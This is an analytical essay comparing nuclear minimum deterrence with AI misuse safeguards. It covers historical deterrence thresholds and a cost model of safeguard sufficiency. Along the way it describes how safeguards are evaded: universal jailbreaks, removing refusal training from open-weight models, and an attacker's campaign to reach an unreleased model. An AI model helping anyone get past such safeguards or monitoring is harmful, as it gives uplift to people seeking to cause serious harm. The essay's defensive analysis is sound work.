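# Minimum deterrence and AI misuse safeguards: does a safeguard that is sufficient today stay sufficient as attackers improve?

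## Minimum deterrence and AI misuse safeguards

Minimum deterrence, also called minimal or finite deterrence, is a nuclear strategy in which a state holds only as many nuclear weapons as it needs to deter an attack. The state estimates how much damage its adversary would refuse to suffer, then builds a force just large enough to inflict that much after absorbing a first strike. It does not try to match the adversary's arsenal or to win a nuclear war. China kept a small arsenal for decades on roughly this reasoning, and India and Pakistan both describe their own policies as "minimum credible deterrence."

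AI misuse safeguards are measures that stop or discourage people from using an AI model to cause harm, for instance to get help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a hospital's computers. Stronger safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, and none can be guaranteed to stop everyone. Developers, like planners of a minimum nuclear deterrent, therefore have to decide how much is enough, in their case against attackers of a given skill and budget. Minimum deterrence has a known weakness here, because the level of threatened damage that deters an adversary can change, making a previously sufficient force insufficient. Attackers of AI models change as well, which makes the nuclear argument relevant to safeguards.

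### How a small arsenal deters

*From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence* (Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich, 2009), a proposal for US policy, defines the only purpose of nuclear weapons under minimum deterrence as deterring the use of nuclear weapons. The weapons are not meant to deter a conventional invasion or a chemical attack, or to destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos. They only have to threaten enough damage to make starting a nuclear war look worse than refraining. The level of expected damage above which an adversary chooses not to attack is the unacceptable-damage threshold.

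*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argues that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." In the 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be safe from one with ten thousand nuclear missiles, since only a madman would risk being hit by the ten bombs. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if each bomber were kept at a separate site, in a shelter that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, he put its chance of surviving the opening attack at around one in a million. A surviving bomber would still need an order from a leadership able to give one, enough fuel to reach the target and a way through the air defences.

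Later advocates of small arsenals accepted this and counted only the weapons that would survive an attack. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010), in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics*, proposed a US force of 311 weapons: 100 land-based missiles, 192 missiles on submarines and 19 bombers. If a surprise attack destroyed half of them, the United States could still strike back more than 150 times. They added that, in theory, two weapons are enough, provided the adversary knows that it cannot destroy the second. Kristensen and colleagues would start at 1,000 warheads and go down to a few hundred, and Cimbala and Korb (2024) take minimum deterrence today to mean at most 1,000 deployed strategic weapons each for the United States, Russia and China. These minimums range from two to a thousand, probably largely because advocates make different guesses about what an adversary would tolerate and how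 much of the force would survive.

A state might keep only a minimum deterrent to save money and to avoid an arms race. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), a hostile article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called the idea "a facile way of keeping defense expenditures down". Supporters would agree that it limits spending but reject the word "facile". Forsyth and colleagues hold that returns on extra weapons diminish quickly, so a large arsenal gives a government very little added benefit. If a state aims its weapons at refineries and power plants rather than at the enemy's missiles, it has no new targets to cover when the enemy builds more missiles. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that this effectively removes the incentive to race.

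That conclusion depends on the retaliatory force staying safe. If new missiles or better ways of finding submarines let the enemy destroy more of the small force, the state has to respond after all.

### The shifting-threshold problem

A deterrent sized to a threshold stops being credible when what is needed to deter rises. This is the shifting-threshold problem. Suppose a state correctly estimates the threshold and builds just enough force to meet it. If deterring the same adversary takes more damage ten years later, the force no longer deters, even though it has lost no weapons and works as well as it did when planners judged it sufficient. Larger arsenals also face this problem, but they have slack to absorb some of the change, which a minimum force lacks by design.

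The argument is about as old as minimum deterrence itself. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a paper for the defence research institute RAND, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) considered the loss that supporters of minimum deterrence had in mind, about ten million Soviet dead. That prospect might well deter an attack in a quiet year. But deterrence, they wrote, "is a matter of comparative risks", in which a government weighs the damage from attacking against what it expects to suffer if it holds back. Soviet leaders who were losing a war on their borders, or who feared a revolt in Eastern Europe, might come to believe that the United States was very likely to strike first and kill as many as 150 million people. Ten million dead could then look like the smaller loss. The loss needed to deter them would have risen within weeks, without any change in either side's weapons.

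Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that the damage needed for deterrence is "not a precise hard number". They considered ten million too low and 150 million more than enough, and declined to draw a line in between. They also expected the adversary to change. By 1970, they expected the United States to be thinking about deterring China, and the damage needed for that was likely to be very different.

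More than half a century later, Keith Payne, a former US defence official and persistent critic of small arsenals, made the point more generally. He wrote in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *2016 United States Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium Special Edition* (2016) that the requirement for deterrence "will change depending on the opponent, the time, and the context." Even someone who knew the right number of weapons today could not rely on it for long.

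Both papers go on to ask for more weapons than minimum deterrence allows, but Kristensen and colleagues, who want far fewer, share the same premise. They write that the punishment a state must threaten "depends on the context and what is being contested". The punishment required can also decrease. Zoellner, in a 2010 paper for the US Air Force's staff college, quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as saying that the meaning of "unacceptable damage" changes in less threatening times, when planners no longer need to assume that an adversary is willing to risk nuclear war. A state that had sized its force for the worst years of the Cold War would then have more weapons than it needs.

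A minimum deterrent can also fail when the threshold stays the same. Wohlstetter and Rowen warned that "changes in weapons technology may remove our deterrent". Fewer weapons would survive or get through, so the damage that the state can credibly threaten would fall towards the threshold. In both cases the state needs a larger or better-protected force, but the remedies and warning signs differ. Planners would study the adversary's missiles and sensors to detect falling survival rates, but would have to study its fears and politics to detect a rising threshold.

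The best reply is that the threshold, wherever it lies, is so low that its movements do not matter. Forsyth and colleagues cite McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, as saying that any government would see the loss of even one city to one hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. If that is right, a force that can strike back 150 times is far above any threshold an adversary is likely to have, and changes in the threshold make no practical difference. Both sides can therefore accept that thresholds move and still disagree about whether they could ever move far enough to exceed what a small force can do.

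Events in peacetime can't settle whether a deterrent is still sufficient. Payne (2026), in *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, points out that when deterrence works "nothing much may appear to happen", and that the absence of an attack has many possible explanations. Until someone attacks, a state whose force has fallen below the threshold sees the same calm as one whose force is well above it. Payne also argues that finding out what would deter a given opponent is not a "one and done" task, because new opponents and crises can appear quickly and an opponent's response to a threat can vary with the stakes and circumstances. Accepting this doesn't require accepting the larger arsenal that Payne also wants, because re-estimating the threshold often and keeping spare capacity are separate ways to deal with changes in it.

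### Punishment and denial

Nuclear retaliation is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. Coleman's encyclopedia article *Deterrence* gives the familiar example of a would-be criminal who decides against a crime for fear of being caught and punished. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or too much work. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* uses the example of a parked car. Installing an alarm or taking the valuables out makes a thief more likely to look for an easier target, even if the thief has no fear of punishment.

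Misuse safeguards work mostly by denial, which means making attackers' work slow, expensive and unreliable. An AI company has limited power to punish. It can close accounts or report users to the police, but it often does not know who its attackers are, and it cannot threaten anything close to nuclear retaliation.

### What safeguards make an attacker spend

A company that offers a model through its own website or servers usually combines several layers of protection, and an attacker has to use up a different resource to get past each one.

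| Layer | What it does | What it makes an attacker spend |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests | Time and skill, to find a request that the model will answer |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen the request and the answer, and block what looks dangerous | More time, because an attempt that gets past the model can still fail at a filter |
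| Monitoring | Programs or staff look through usage, often afterwards, for patterns that no single message shows | Risk of exposure, which grows with the number of attempts |
| Account bans | The company shuts out users it has caught | Money and delay, to regain access |
| Identity checks | Users prove who they are before they can use the most sensitive abilities | Risk, for those who give their real name; money and effort, for those who avoid giving it |

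The layers of safeguards depend on one another, so judging them one at a time can be misleading. A ban is a trivial penalty if a new account takes a minute to open, but it becomes a serious one if every account needs a verified identity. With filters alone, an attacker can keep retrying freely. If a monitoring team also notices failed attempts, then trial and error, the main method many attackers have, becomes risky.

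Nearly all of this protection disappears with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Filters, monitoring, bans and identity checks run on the company's own servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. The refusal training comes with the copy, but users can remove it, and the developer cannot patch a copy already on someone else's machine.

Developers test how well the layers hold by hiring or building a red team, people or programs that attack a safeguard on the defender's behalf to find its weaknesses. The most serious weakness a red team can find is a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a domain. A harmful project can involve dozens of questions, and a universal jailbreak lets an attacker do the work of getting past the safeguards once, when they might otherwise have to start over for each question.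 If the discoverer publishes it, later attackers may need almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

How much a safeguard matters depends on uplift, which is how much an AI model raises someone's chance of causing harm above what it would be without the model. A safeguard on information available in any library protects very little, however hard it is to bypass.

### Evasion cost, tolerated cost and margin

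A safeguard's evasion cost is the time, money and risk it takes an attacker to get past it. The tolerated cost is the most that the attacker is willing and able to bear. It is the counterpart of the unacceptable-damage threshold, and like that threshold it depends on the adversary, so the defender can only estimate it. The margin is the evasion cost divided by the tolerated cost. The safeguard deters that attacker while the margin is above one, but if the margin is below one, the attacker can get through at a cost they will tolerate.

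A safeguard can stop deterring attackers even if the developer never weakens it. In an example with invented numbers, getting past a safeguard costs $20,000 in time, money and risk, and the most determined attacker it is meant to stop would give up at $8,000. The margin is the ratio of the two, 2.5. A year later, better tools have halved the evasion cost to $10,000. That alone would reduce the margin to 1.25, and the safeguard would still deter the attacker. But the tolerated cost has also risen by half, to $12,000, perhaps because the model has become more capable and its help is worth more to the attacker. The margin is now about 0.83, so the safeguard no longer deters the attacker, though neither change alone would have brought the margin below 1.

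The safeguard in that example can fail in the same two ways as a minimum deterrent. It can become easier to evade, much as a country can lose its retaliatory weapons to an enemy's new technology. Attackers can also become willing to put more effort into evading it, which resembles an enemy becoming willing to accept more damage. AI defenders sometimes get advance notice of such changes. The adaptation buffer is the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to get it cheaply. Defenders can use this time to strengthen a safeguard or prepare for its failure.

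A developer who calls a safeguard sufficient is therefore making a claim about a ratio, and attackers can change both of its terms. The claim may be correct when the developer makes it, but it may not remain so as attackers change.

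## How nuclear deterrence thresholds moved

A minimum deterrent can fail because the adversary becomes willing to tolerate more damage, or because it learns to limit the retaliation by destroying weapons before launch or shooting them down in flight. Arguments about deterrence often treat these two causes as one, but only the first changes the threshold of unacceptable damage.

In an invented example, a state has 40 warheads. It expects half of them to survive a first strike and four in five of the survivors to get through, so it can destroy 16 cities. That is enough to deter an adversary that would not accept losing more than ten. If the adversary builds defences that let only two in five through, the state can destroy just eight cities and its force is too small to deter. The force is also too small if the defences stay the same but the adversary, in a desperate war, would now accept losing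 20 cities.

Most of the documented problems have come from blunting. In the American, British, Chinese and Pakistani cases, there is no clear instance of an adversary coming to tolerate more damage, although some governments did change their estimates of what an adversary would tolerate.

### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, set the best-known figure for unacceptable damage. He rejected a minimum deterrent because deterrence might fail and the United States would then need to strike military targets, according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* (1961), a staff summary of McNamara's plans. But he also needed a reason to refuse some of the missiles the Air Force wanted, and "assured destruction" gave him one. The term meant the damage that American forces had to be able to do to Soviet society after absorbing a surprise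 attack.

His first version, in November 1963, called for destroying 150 cities, 30 per cent of the population (68 million people) and half of industry, along with the government and its military controls. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, the budget director, Gordon (1963), used the Defense Department's own figures to argue for buying Minuteman missiles more slowly. The figures show the damage the whole American force would do in 1969, under pessimistic assumptions, with different numbers of these land-based missiles.

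| Minuteman missiles | Soviet dead | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 66 million | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 68 million | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 73 million | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 75 million | 33% | 54% |

In the bad case, 1,000 missiles would have matched McNamara's standard to within a percentage point, and the United States ended up with 1,000. Under the conditions the department expected, bombers and submarines would have met the population and industry goals without any Minuteman missiles. The match between the standard and the size of the force may be a coincidence of round numbers, but the number of missiles also had a political origin. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes Bundy, then national security adviser, as saying that McNamara picked a figure "that Congress would find acceptably large". The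 Air Force had wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000.

A year later, in December 1964, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* lowered the population figure to 25 per cent, or 55 million people, and raised the industrial figure to more than two-thirds. It conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction deterrence required. Later in the decade, officials settled on 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

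The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this period summarises the reasoning, as two of McNamara's analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later described it. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would raise those shares to 21 and 72 per cent. Beyond that, each extra warhead added less and less damage for its price. The planners set the required level of destruction roughly where the damage curve began to flatten. That was a sensible way to decide when to stop buying warheads, but it was not based on what Soviet leaders feared. The required number of dead fell by 13 million between 1963 and 1964, even though the losses needed to deter the Soviets may not have changed.

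The Soviet Union did, however, try to weaken American retaliation. McNamara reported in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966) that it was building missile defences around Moscow, which might start working in 1967 or early 1968 and have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. The United States had already spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on penetration aids, devices such as decoys that help warheads get past defences. A second 1966 memorandum with the same title, on the whole strategic force, considered a far larger Soviet system costing about $25 billion over five years. McNamara judged that Poseidon, a new submarine missile with several warheads, and more penetration aids for Minuteman would keep American retaliation adequate even against that system. Together they would cost about $3.4 billion, also over five years.

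Poseidon, the American response to the Moscow defences, entered service in 1971, at about the time those defences were due to be complete. The response was quick because the United States had started work on penetration aids years before there was a Soviet system to penetrate. McNamara defended this approach as a principle in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, arguing that planners should assume the "worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it. A planner who follows that rule has more than a minimum force, so the American case shows how a state with ample spare capacity responds when defences weaken its deterrent.

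### Britain and Moscow

British officials came to much lower numbers for the same adversary. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) recounts that the Joint Intelligence Committee adopted two criteria in 1962, the destruction of five Soviet cities or of 20, with Moscow on both lists. The lower criterion was based on the idea that Britain only had to leave the Soviet Union weaker relative to the United States, not ruin it. A British study group had calculated that causing a Soviet "breakdown" would take several hundred weapons, but the Ministry of Defence never tried to buy that many.

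The requirement to be able to destroy the Soviet capital became known as the Moscow criterion. Moscow was also the city with missile defences. By 1972 the ministry feared that these would make Britain's Polaris submarine missiles ineffective, and it commissioned a new study of what the force had to be able to do. Britain then developed Chevaline, an upgrade that gave Polaris tougher warheads and many decoys. It entered service in 1982, about fourteen years after the first Moscow interceptors were due to work.

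Successive governments kept the Chevaline project secret until January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, said it would cost about £1,000 million. He refused to give a yearly breakdown because it would reveal the timetable, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. Two years later, in Hansard (1982), Lord Jenkins of Putney suggested that the original estimate had been less than £450 million. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1985) put the cost of the original Polaris programme at about £330 million between 1963 and 1972, or very roughly £3,300 million in 1984–85 prices. In the same prices, Chevaline and a set of new rocket motors for the missiles cost about £2,000 million. Keeping the deterrent working therefore cost Britain about 60 per cent as much as the original programme, though part of that money went on replacing ageing motors, which had nothing to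 do with Soviet defences.

This was blunting, because the ministry was worried about Soviet interceptors, not about the Soviet Union becoming more willing to lose cities. But the interceptors mattered so much only because Britain insisted on targeting Moscow. Leningrad and Kiev had no comparable protection, so a government that thought their loss would deter the Soviet Union could have targeted them instead and saved money. Ainslie argues that the ministry's desire for particular weapons changed its view of how much damage was enough. He was writing for Scottish CND, which campaigns against British nuclear weapons, so he had reason to favour that reading. But McNamara's figures were also suspiciously close to the force he was buying, which makes Ainslie's reading more plausible.

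### China

China has been the closest of the four to a pure minimum deterrent, at least until recently. For years it relied on about 20 missiles in silos to threaten the continental United States. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes the Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang saying that a devastating counter-attack on "one or two US big cities" would be enough to make an attacker pause.

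American weapons threatened that force in two ways. More accurate missiles could destroy it in its silos. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a surprise attack had a chance of "well above 95 percent" of destroying all 20 missiles. Missile defences could then intercept any that survived. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting such defences in 2002 and installed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004. A few dozen interceptors would do little against hundreds of Russian warheads, but they matter a great deal to a country that might have only one or two missiles left. Keith Payne called Lieber and Press's work a "gross mischaracterization" of American policy. He may be right, but Chinese planners still have to worry about what the weapons could do if that policy changed.

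China first made its missiles harder to find and later built many more of them. Its first road-mobile intercontinental missile entered service around 2006, after about two decades of development. In 2021, researchers using satellite images found about 300 new silos under construction. The US Defense Department estimated China's warhead stockpile to be in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. China does not publish the cost of these programs.

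Blunting probably explains the mobile missiles well, although China began developing them in the 1980s, long before the Alaskan interceptors. It explains the later build-up less well. A stockpile of 600 warheads could also be meant for a war over Taiwan, or to give China the same standing as the United States and Russia. In either case, China would be giving up minimum deterrence rather than repairing it.

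### Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, mainly to offset India's larger conventional forces. The threat to Indian cities was supposed to rule out an Indian invasion. When militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India took weeks to mobilise its army and did not invade. In 2004 Indian officers outlined a faster plan, later known as Cold Start, in which armoured units would seize a shallow strip of Pakistani territory within days. They hoped the attack would be too small for Pakistan to answer by destroying an Indian city, since it would lose its own cities in return.

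Neither cause fits this case neatly. India was still unwilling to lose Delhi and could not reliably stop Pakistani missiles, but it had found a kind of attack against which Pakistan's existing threat was not believable. Pakistan's problem looks more like blunting than a change in tolerance, though Cold Start would have reduced the credibility of the threat without affecting the weapons themselves.

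Pakistan responded to India's Cold Start doctrine by threatening to use nuclear weapons on a smaller scale. In April 2011, seven years after India announced the doctrine, Pakistan first tested Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres for use against troops on the battlefield. In September 2013 it announced a policy of "full spectrum deterrence", which covers everything from a limited incursion to all-out war, though officials continued to call the policy a form of minimum deterrence. Pakistan has not published the cost, and the risks may matter more than the money. Short-range weapons near a front line are harder to guard, and commanders may feel pressure to use them before the enemy overruns them.

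Pakistan's wider deterrent has not prevented all attacks. India bombed a target inside Pakistan in February 2019, and the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025. No Indian armoured column has crossed the border, which Nasr is meant to prevent, but India may not have wanted to send one.

### Is one city enough?

Bundy thought strategists who called tens of millions of deaths "acceptable" were living in an unreal world. His own threshold for deterrence, the loss of a single city, is so low that changes in it would hardly matter even to a state with a small nuclear force.

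Boyd tries to support this with revealed preference, the economists' idea that what people pay for shows what they want. The United States has paid for radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union and for about 1,400 more at its own ports. It also invaded Iraq partly because it feared a bomb that did not exist. Boyd argues that a government that goes to such lengths to avoid one nuclear explosion would not start a war that made one likely.

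Boyd extends the argument to blunting. If one explosion is intolerable, an attacker must destroy every means of causing one, including the material for making new bombs. When Boyd wrote, China had about 1.8 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for about 225 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate of roughly eight kilograms each. A Chinese government that had lost all its missiles could still build a crude weapon and send it by boat months later. Boyd accepts that such a government might not dare to, for fear of what would follow. South Africa secretly built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, and some of its own leaders doubted that the bombs could credibly deter an invasion.

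Lieber and Press object that history does not support the one-city threshold. They argue that countries entered both world wars by taking gambles that were often worse than the prospect of losing a city. Boyd answers that anyone who believes countries are that reckless has to go back seven decades for an example. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because there has been no all-out war between great powers in those decades, so we can't tell from them what leaders would risk in one.

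The detectors are similarly limited, because they show only how much a government will spend to avoid a bomb when it gains nothing by running the risk. A leader who expects to lose a war, or to suffer a first strike, is choosing between two terrible outcomes, as Wohlstetter and Rowen had pointed out in 1959. Boyd considers this explanation and finds it incredible that one person could view the same explosion so differently. But it seems quite possible, since people who would never normally jump from a third-floor window will do so if the building is on fire.

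Payne argues against the one-city view on the grounds that no one can predict what will deter a particular opponent. In his 2026 essay, he lists people who defied threats that should have stopped them, from the leaders of Melos in 416 BC to Saddam Hussein in 1991. He argues that deterrence works only if an opponent feels free to back down, and that some do not because of faith, ideology, honour or personal pride.

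Payne says some opponents are hard to deter because of how they make decisions, not because of the details of the threat. If he is right, this does not support a larger arsenal, because 3,000 warheads will not stop an opponent who cannot back down any more than 300 will. A state should instead prepare for deterrence to fail. Payne's separate argument for more weapons is that opponents value different things. The Carter administration concluded that Soviet leaders cared most about their political control and their armed forces. These are harder to destroy than cities, so threatening them takes more weapons and more accurate ones.

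The early Cold War supports Payne's view on prediction. In 1962 British officials thought that threatening five cities might be enough to deter the Soviet Union, and in 1963 American officials asked for 150. Both were assessing the same government with much of the same intelligence. The Soviet Union attacked neither country, as Bundy would have expected, but the outcome would have been the same if it had never intended to attack.

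Boyd's method of inferring leaders' beliefs from their spending causes problems for his argument outside the United States. If British leaders had been sure that the threat of losing Leningrad would deter the Soviet Union, they would not have needed to spend £1,000 million on being able to hit Moscow. If Chinese leaders still thought that threatening one or two cities was enough, they would have needed only a modest number of mobile missiles. Perhaps these governments wanted the weapons for other reasons, as Ainslie suspects of the British. If so, spending, including spending on radiation detectors, is poor evidence of what leaders believe about deterrence.

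Pakistan's difficulty is making its nuclear threat credible, which the one-city argument does not address. Everyone involved could agree that losing Delhi would be intolerable to India and still doubt that Pakistan would destroy the city over a few kilometres of desert. Bundy's and Boyd's arguments are strongest for deterring a surprise nuclear attack.

### Fitting the deterrent to the adversary

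Payne's remedy for uncertainty is "tailoring", which means studying each opponent and adapting threats, messages and forces to what that opponent values. In a companion essay, *Conceptual Challenges of “Tailoring” Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Christopher Ford agrees with the aim but doubts that a state can build an arsenal that way. Ford is a former US assistant secretary of state and does not advocate small forces.

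He doubts, first, that a state can know enough about a foreign leader to tailor deterrence closely. It would need a detailed picture of how the leader and everyone who matters around that leader think, and some of that picture will always be wrong. The picture also goes out of date. Stalin and Gorbachev would not have responded to the same threats, and a single leader can change while in office. A state facing both Russia and China can also send each a different message, but it has only one arsenal to back up both.

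The most serious of these problems for a minimum force is that, as Ford points out, an adversary's leaders and circumstances can change much faster than anyone can build nuclear weapons. After the Cold War, the United States cut both its arsenal and its weapons factories to suit a friendlier world. It once made between 1,000 and 2,000 plutonium cores for warheads a year. Two new production lines are supposed to make a combined 80 a year, and the second may not start until the mid-2030s. For now, the country can enlarge its deployed force quickly only by bringing back retired warheads, which it has because earlier planners chose not to cut as far as they could have.

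Ford therefore proposes "supersufficiency", a force larger and more flexible than the state needs at any given moment. He would confine tailoring to doctrine and signalling, which a government can revise quickly. Payne replies to such criticisms that imperfect tailoring is still better than none, and that studying an opponent may at least reveal in time that deterrence will not work. Payne also wants spare capacity as insurance, so the two positions are close. Ford accepts that preventing a surprise attack takes the least tailoring and might need only a secure retaliatory force. Trying to control a limited war, or to reduce the damage from an unlimited one, requires more. Ford thus concedes a good deal to Bundy, and his view fits what happened to Pakistan.

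Supersufficiency sets no upper limit on an arsenal. Ford recommends as much excess as a country can afford, which gives a planner no way to tell a prudent reserve from a wasteful one. McNamara's curve had faults, but it at least provided a basis for refusing more weapons beyond a certain point.

Ford's argument about delay is stronger. Britain needed ten years to counter defences that it had watched the Soviet Union build, and during that time it could not be confident of meeting its own criterion. The United States had a counter to the same defences ready almost at once, more because it had been working on decoys since about 1960 than because it had thousands of warheads. Such development work is a cheaper reserve than extra warheads, and Ford's proposal allows for it. He values the capacity to develop and produce weapons at least as highly as existing weapons, and more highly when the threat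 is low.

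## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Most parts of a minimum deterrent have a counterpart in misuse safeguards, though some pairs match better than others.

| Part | Minimum deterrence | Misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer | A state with a small arsenal | The company that runs the model |
| Adversary | One or two known governments | A large number of users, many of them anonymous |
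| Threat | Retaliation after an attack | The time, money and exposure that an attack uses up |
| Threshold | The damage the adversary refuses to suffer | The cost at which the attacker gives up (tolerated cost) |
| What weakens the threat | Missile defences, more accurate missiles | Better skills and tools, which lower evasion cost |
| What moves the threshold | A desperate war, a new leader | A more useful model, which raises tolerated cost |

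The thresholds correspond well because both are unknown. Payne quotes a guess that the nuclear threshold is closer to ten cities than to two or fifty, and a more recent proposal for 400 to 500 warheads still has to assume an answer. AI companies know just as little about what attackers will tolerate. But they can measure the other half of the ratio by paying a red team to attack a safeguard and recording what resources the attack takes. States can't run a similar test of nuclear war. The adversaries and the threats correspond less well, and they cause most of the problems with the comparison.

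### Skill and prize

Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) gives a way to distinguish a weaker threat from a higher threshold. He defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail in a crisis. If w is the value of winning, s the loss from giving way and d the damage from a strike, resolve is (w + s) / (w + d). A missile defence that stops half the damage replaces d with d/2. Powell notes that the state's resolve stays the same, but the state behaves as if its resolve were higher.

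In an invented example, winning is worth 10 to a state, giving way is worth −10 and suffering a strike is worth −190. The state will accept a risk of a strike of up to 20/200, or 10 per cent. With a shield that halves the damage, it will accept up to 20/105, or 19 per cent. Without the shield but with the stakes doubled, so that winning is worth 20 and giving way −20, it will accept up to 40/210, also 19 per cent. An opponent who saw only the state's behaviour could not tell whether it had gained a shield or its stakes had doubled.

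Rising attacker skill has the same effect as the shield. Someone who learns to get past a safeguard in two days instead of two weeks is willing to put in no more effort than before, but the safeguard now takes less effort to beat. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe this change for hacking in general in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Skilled labour used to be so scarce that attackers saved their best work for a few valuable targets. AI agents make each attempt so cheap that attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. They argue that existing safeguards "depend on presumptions about the resources and capabilities of attackers", which become less reliable as agents improve.

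A more valuable prize, such as a more capable model, raises the threshold for deterring attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had been extorting money from hotel-booking and payment firms. The criminal then turned to the AI industry and attacked about thirty companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and the criminal tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed. One case with no earlier figure for comparison can't establish that attackers now tolerate more effort and risk, though it is consistent with such a rise.

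In the nuclear cases, the two changes usually had separate causes. Interceptors around Moscow, for example, did not make Soviet leaders more desperate. With AI, a single release can cause both. A stronger model makes safeguards easier to evade because attackers can use it against them, and it makes attackers willing to put up with more because the model is more attractive to misuse. Defenders can use the stronger model too, so the safeguard's margin does not have to shrink, but a developer who plans for only one of the changes will probably overestimate how long the safeguard will last.

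### A condition for keeping attackers away

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) express the same problem as a formula in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. Here, the defender decides how much to spend on finding and repairing holes, and a single attacker then decides how hard to search for one.

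Both sides are racing to find the same hole. The defender finds holes at a rate m. An attacker who puts in an amount of effort a finds them at a rate r × a, where r is the number of holes found per unit of effort. The attacker's chance of getting there first is its share of the combined rate, ra / (ra + m). After a breach the defender repairs the hole at a rate μ, so it stays open for an average time of 1/μ. If an open hole earns the attacker v per unit of time, a breach is worth v/μ. Effort costs c per unit, and the attacker pays for all of it in advance. The expected payoff is therefore

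(v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − c × a.

The first bit of effort is the most productive, because further searching adds less and less to the chance of winning. If the first bit doesn't pay, no larger amount will. When a is very small, the chance of winning is about ra/m, so each unit of effort brings in v × r / (m × μ) and costs c. The attacker stays away when the gain is no greater than the cost, which means when

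m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

Rearranged, the condition expresses the same margin as c × m / r ≥ v / μ. The left side is the evasion cost, the average amount a small-scale attacker would spend per successful breach. The right side is what a breach is worth, and therefore the highest cost that an attacker who cares only about profit would tolerate. Skill (r) appears only in the evasion cost and the prize (v) only in the tolerated cost, but doubling either one doubles the requirement. Repair is part of the defence, but it lowers the tolerated cost by shortening the time an attacker can benefit from a breach.

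In an invented example, the defender finds two holes a month and repairs breaches at a rate of four a month, so a hole stays open for about a week. The product of the two rates is 8. An open hole earns the attacker $60,000 a month, and $1,000 buys enough effort to find 0.1 holes a month. The product required to deter the attacker is therefore 60,000 × 0.1 / 1,000, or 6, so the attacker stays away. A breach costs the attacker $20,000 to achieve and is worth $15,000, which gives a margin of 1.33.

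Suppose the attacker's skill doubles every eight months while everything else stays the same. When the condition fails, the attacker searches, and the chance of a breach is 1 − √(mμ/θ), where θ is the requirement v × r / c.

| Months from now | Requirement (the defender has 8) | Evasion cost (a breach is worth $15,000) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $20,000 | 0% |
| 3.3 | 8 | $15,000 | 0% |
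| 8 | 12 | $10,000 | 18% |
| 16 | 24 | $5,000 | 42% |
| 24 | 48 | $2,500 | 59% |

With a margin of a third, deterrence fails after about 3.3 months. The failure is mild at first. At eight months, the attacker's best plan is to spend about $2,250 for an 18 per cent chance at a breach worth $15,000, for an expected profit of around $500. The percentages apply to each hole that the two sides race to find, so a system where new holes keep appearing would suffer breaches more often than the table might suggest.

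To keep up, the defender has to double m × μ every eight months, for example by doubling one of the rates or raising both by about 41 per cent. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the defender buys the cheapest mix of the two capabilities, their total cost grows with the square root of the requirement, so quadrupling the requirement only doubles the cost. That result is encouraging, but it assumes that each improvement costs the same as the last. In practice, later improvements would probably cost more because red teams probably find the easy holes first.

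They also show that deterrence can be possible but not worth the cost. As attackers become more skilful, a defender who wants to minimise total spending and losses will eventually leave a few attacks profitable. That may be a sensible policy for scams, whose losses are limited, but it would be a poor one for biological weapons, where a single breach could cause enormous losses.

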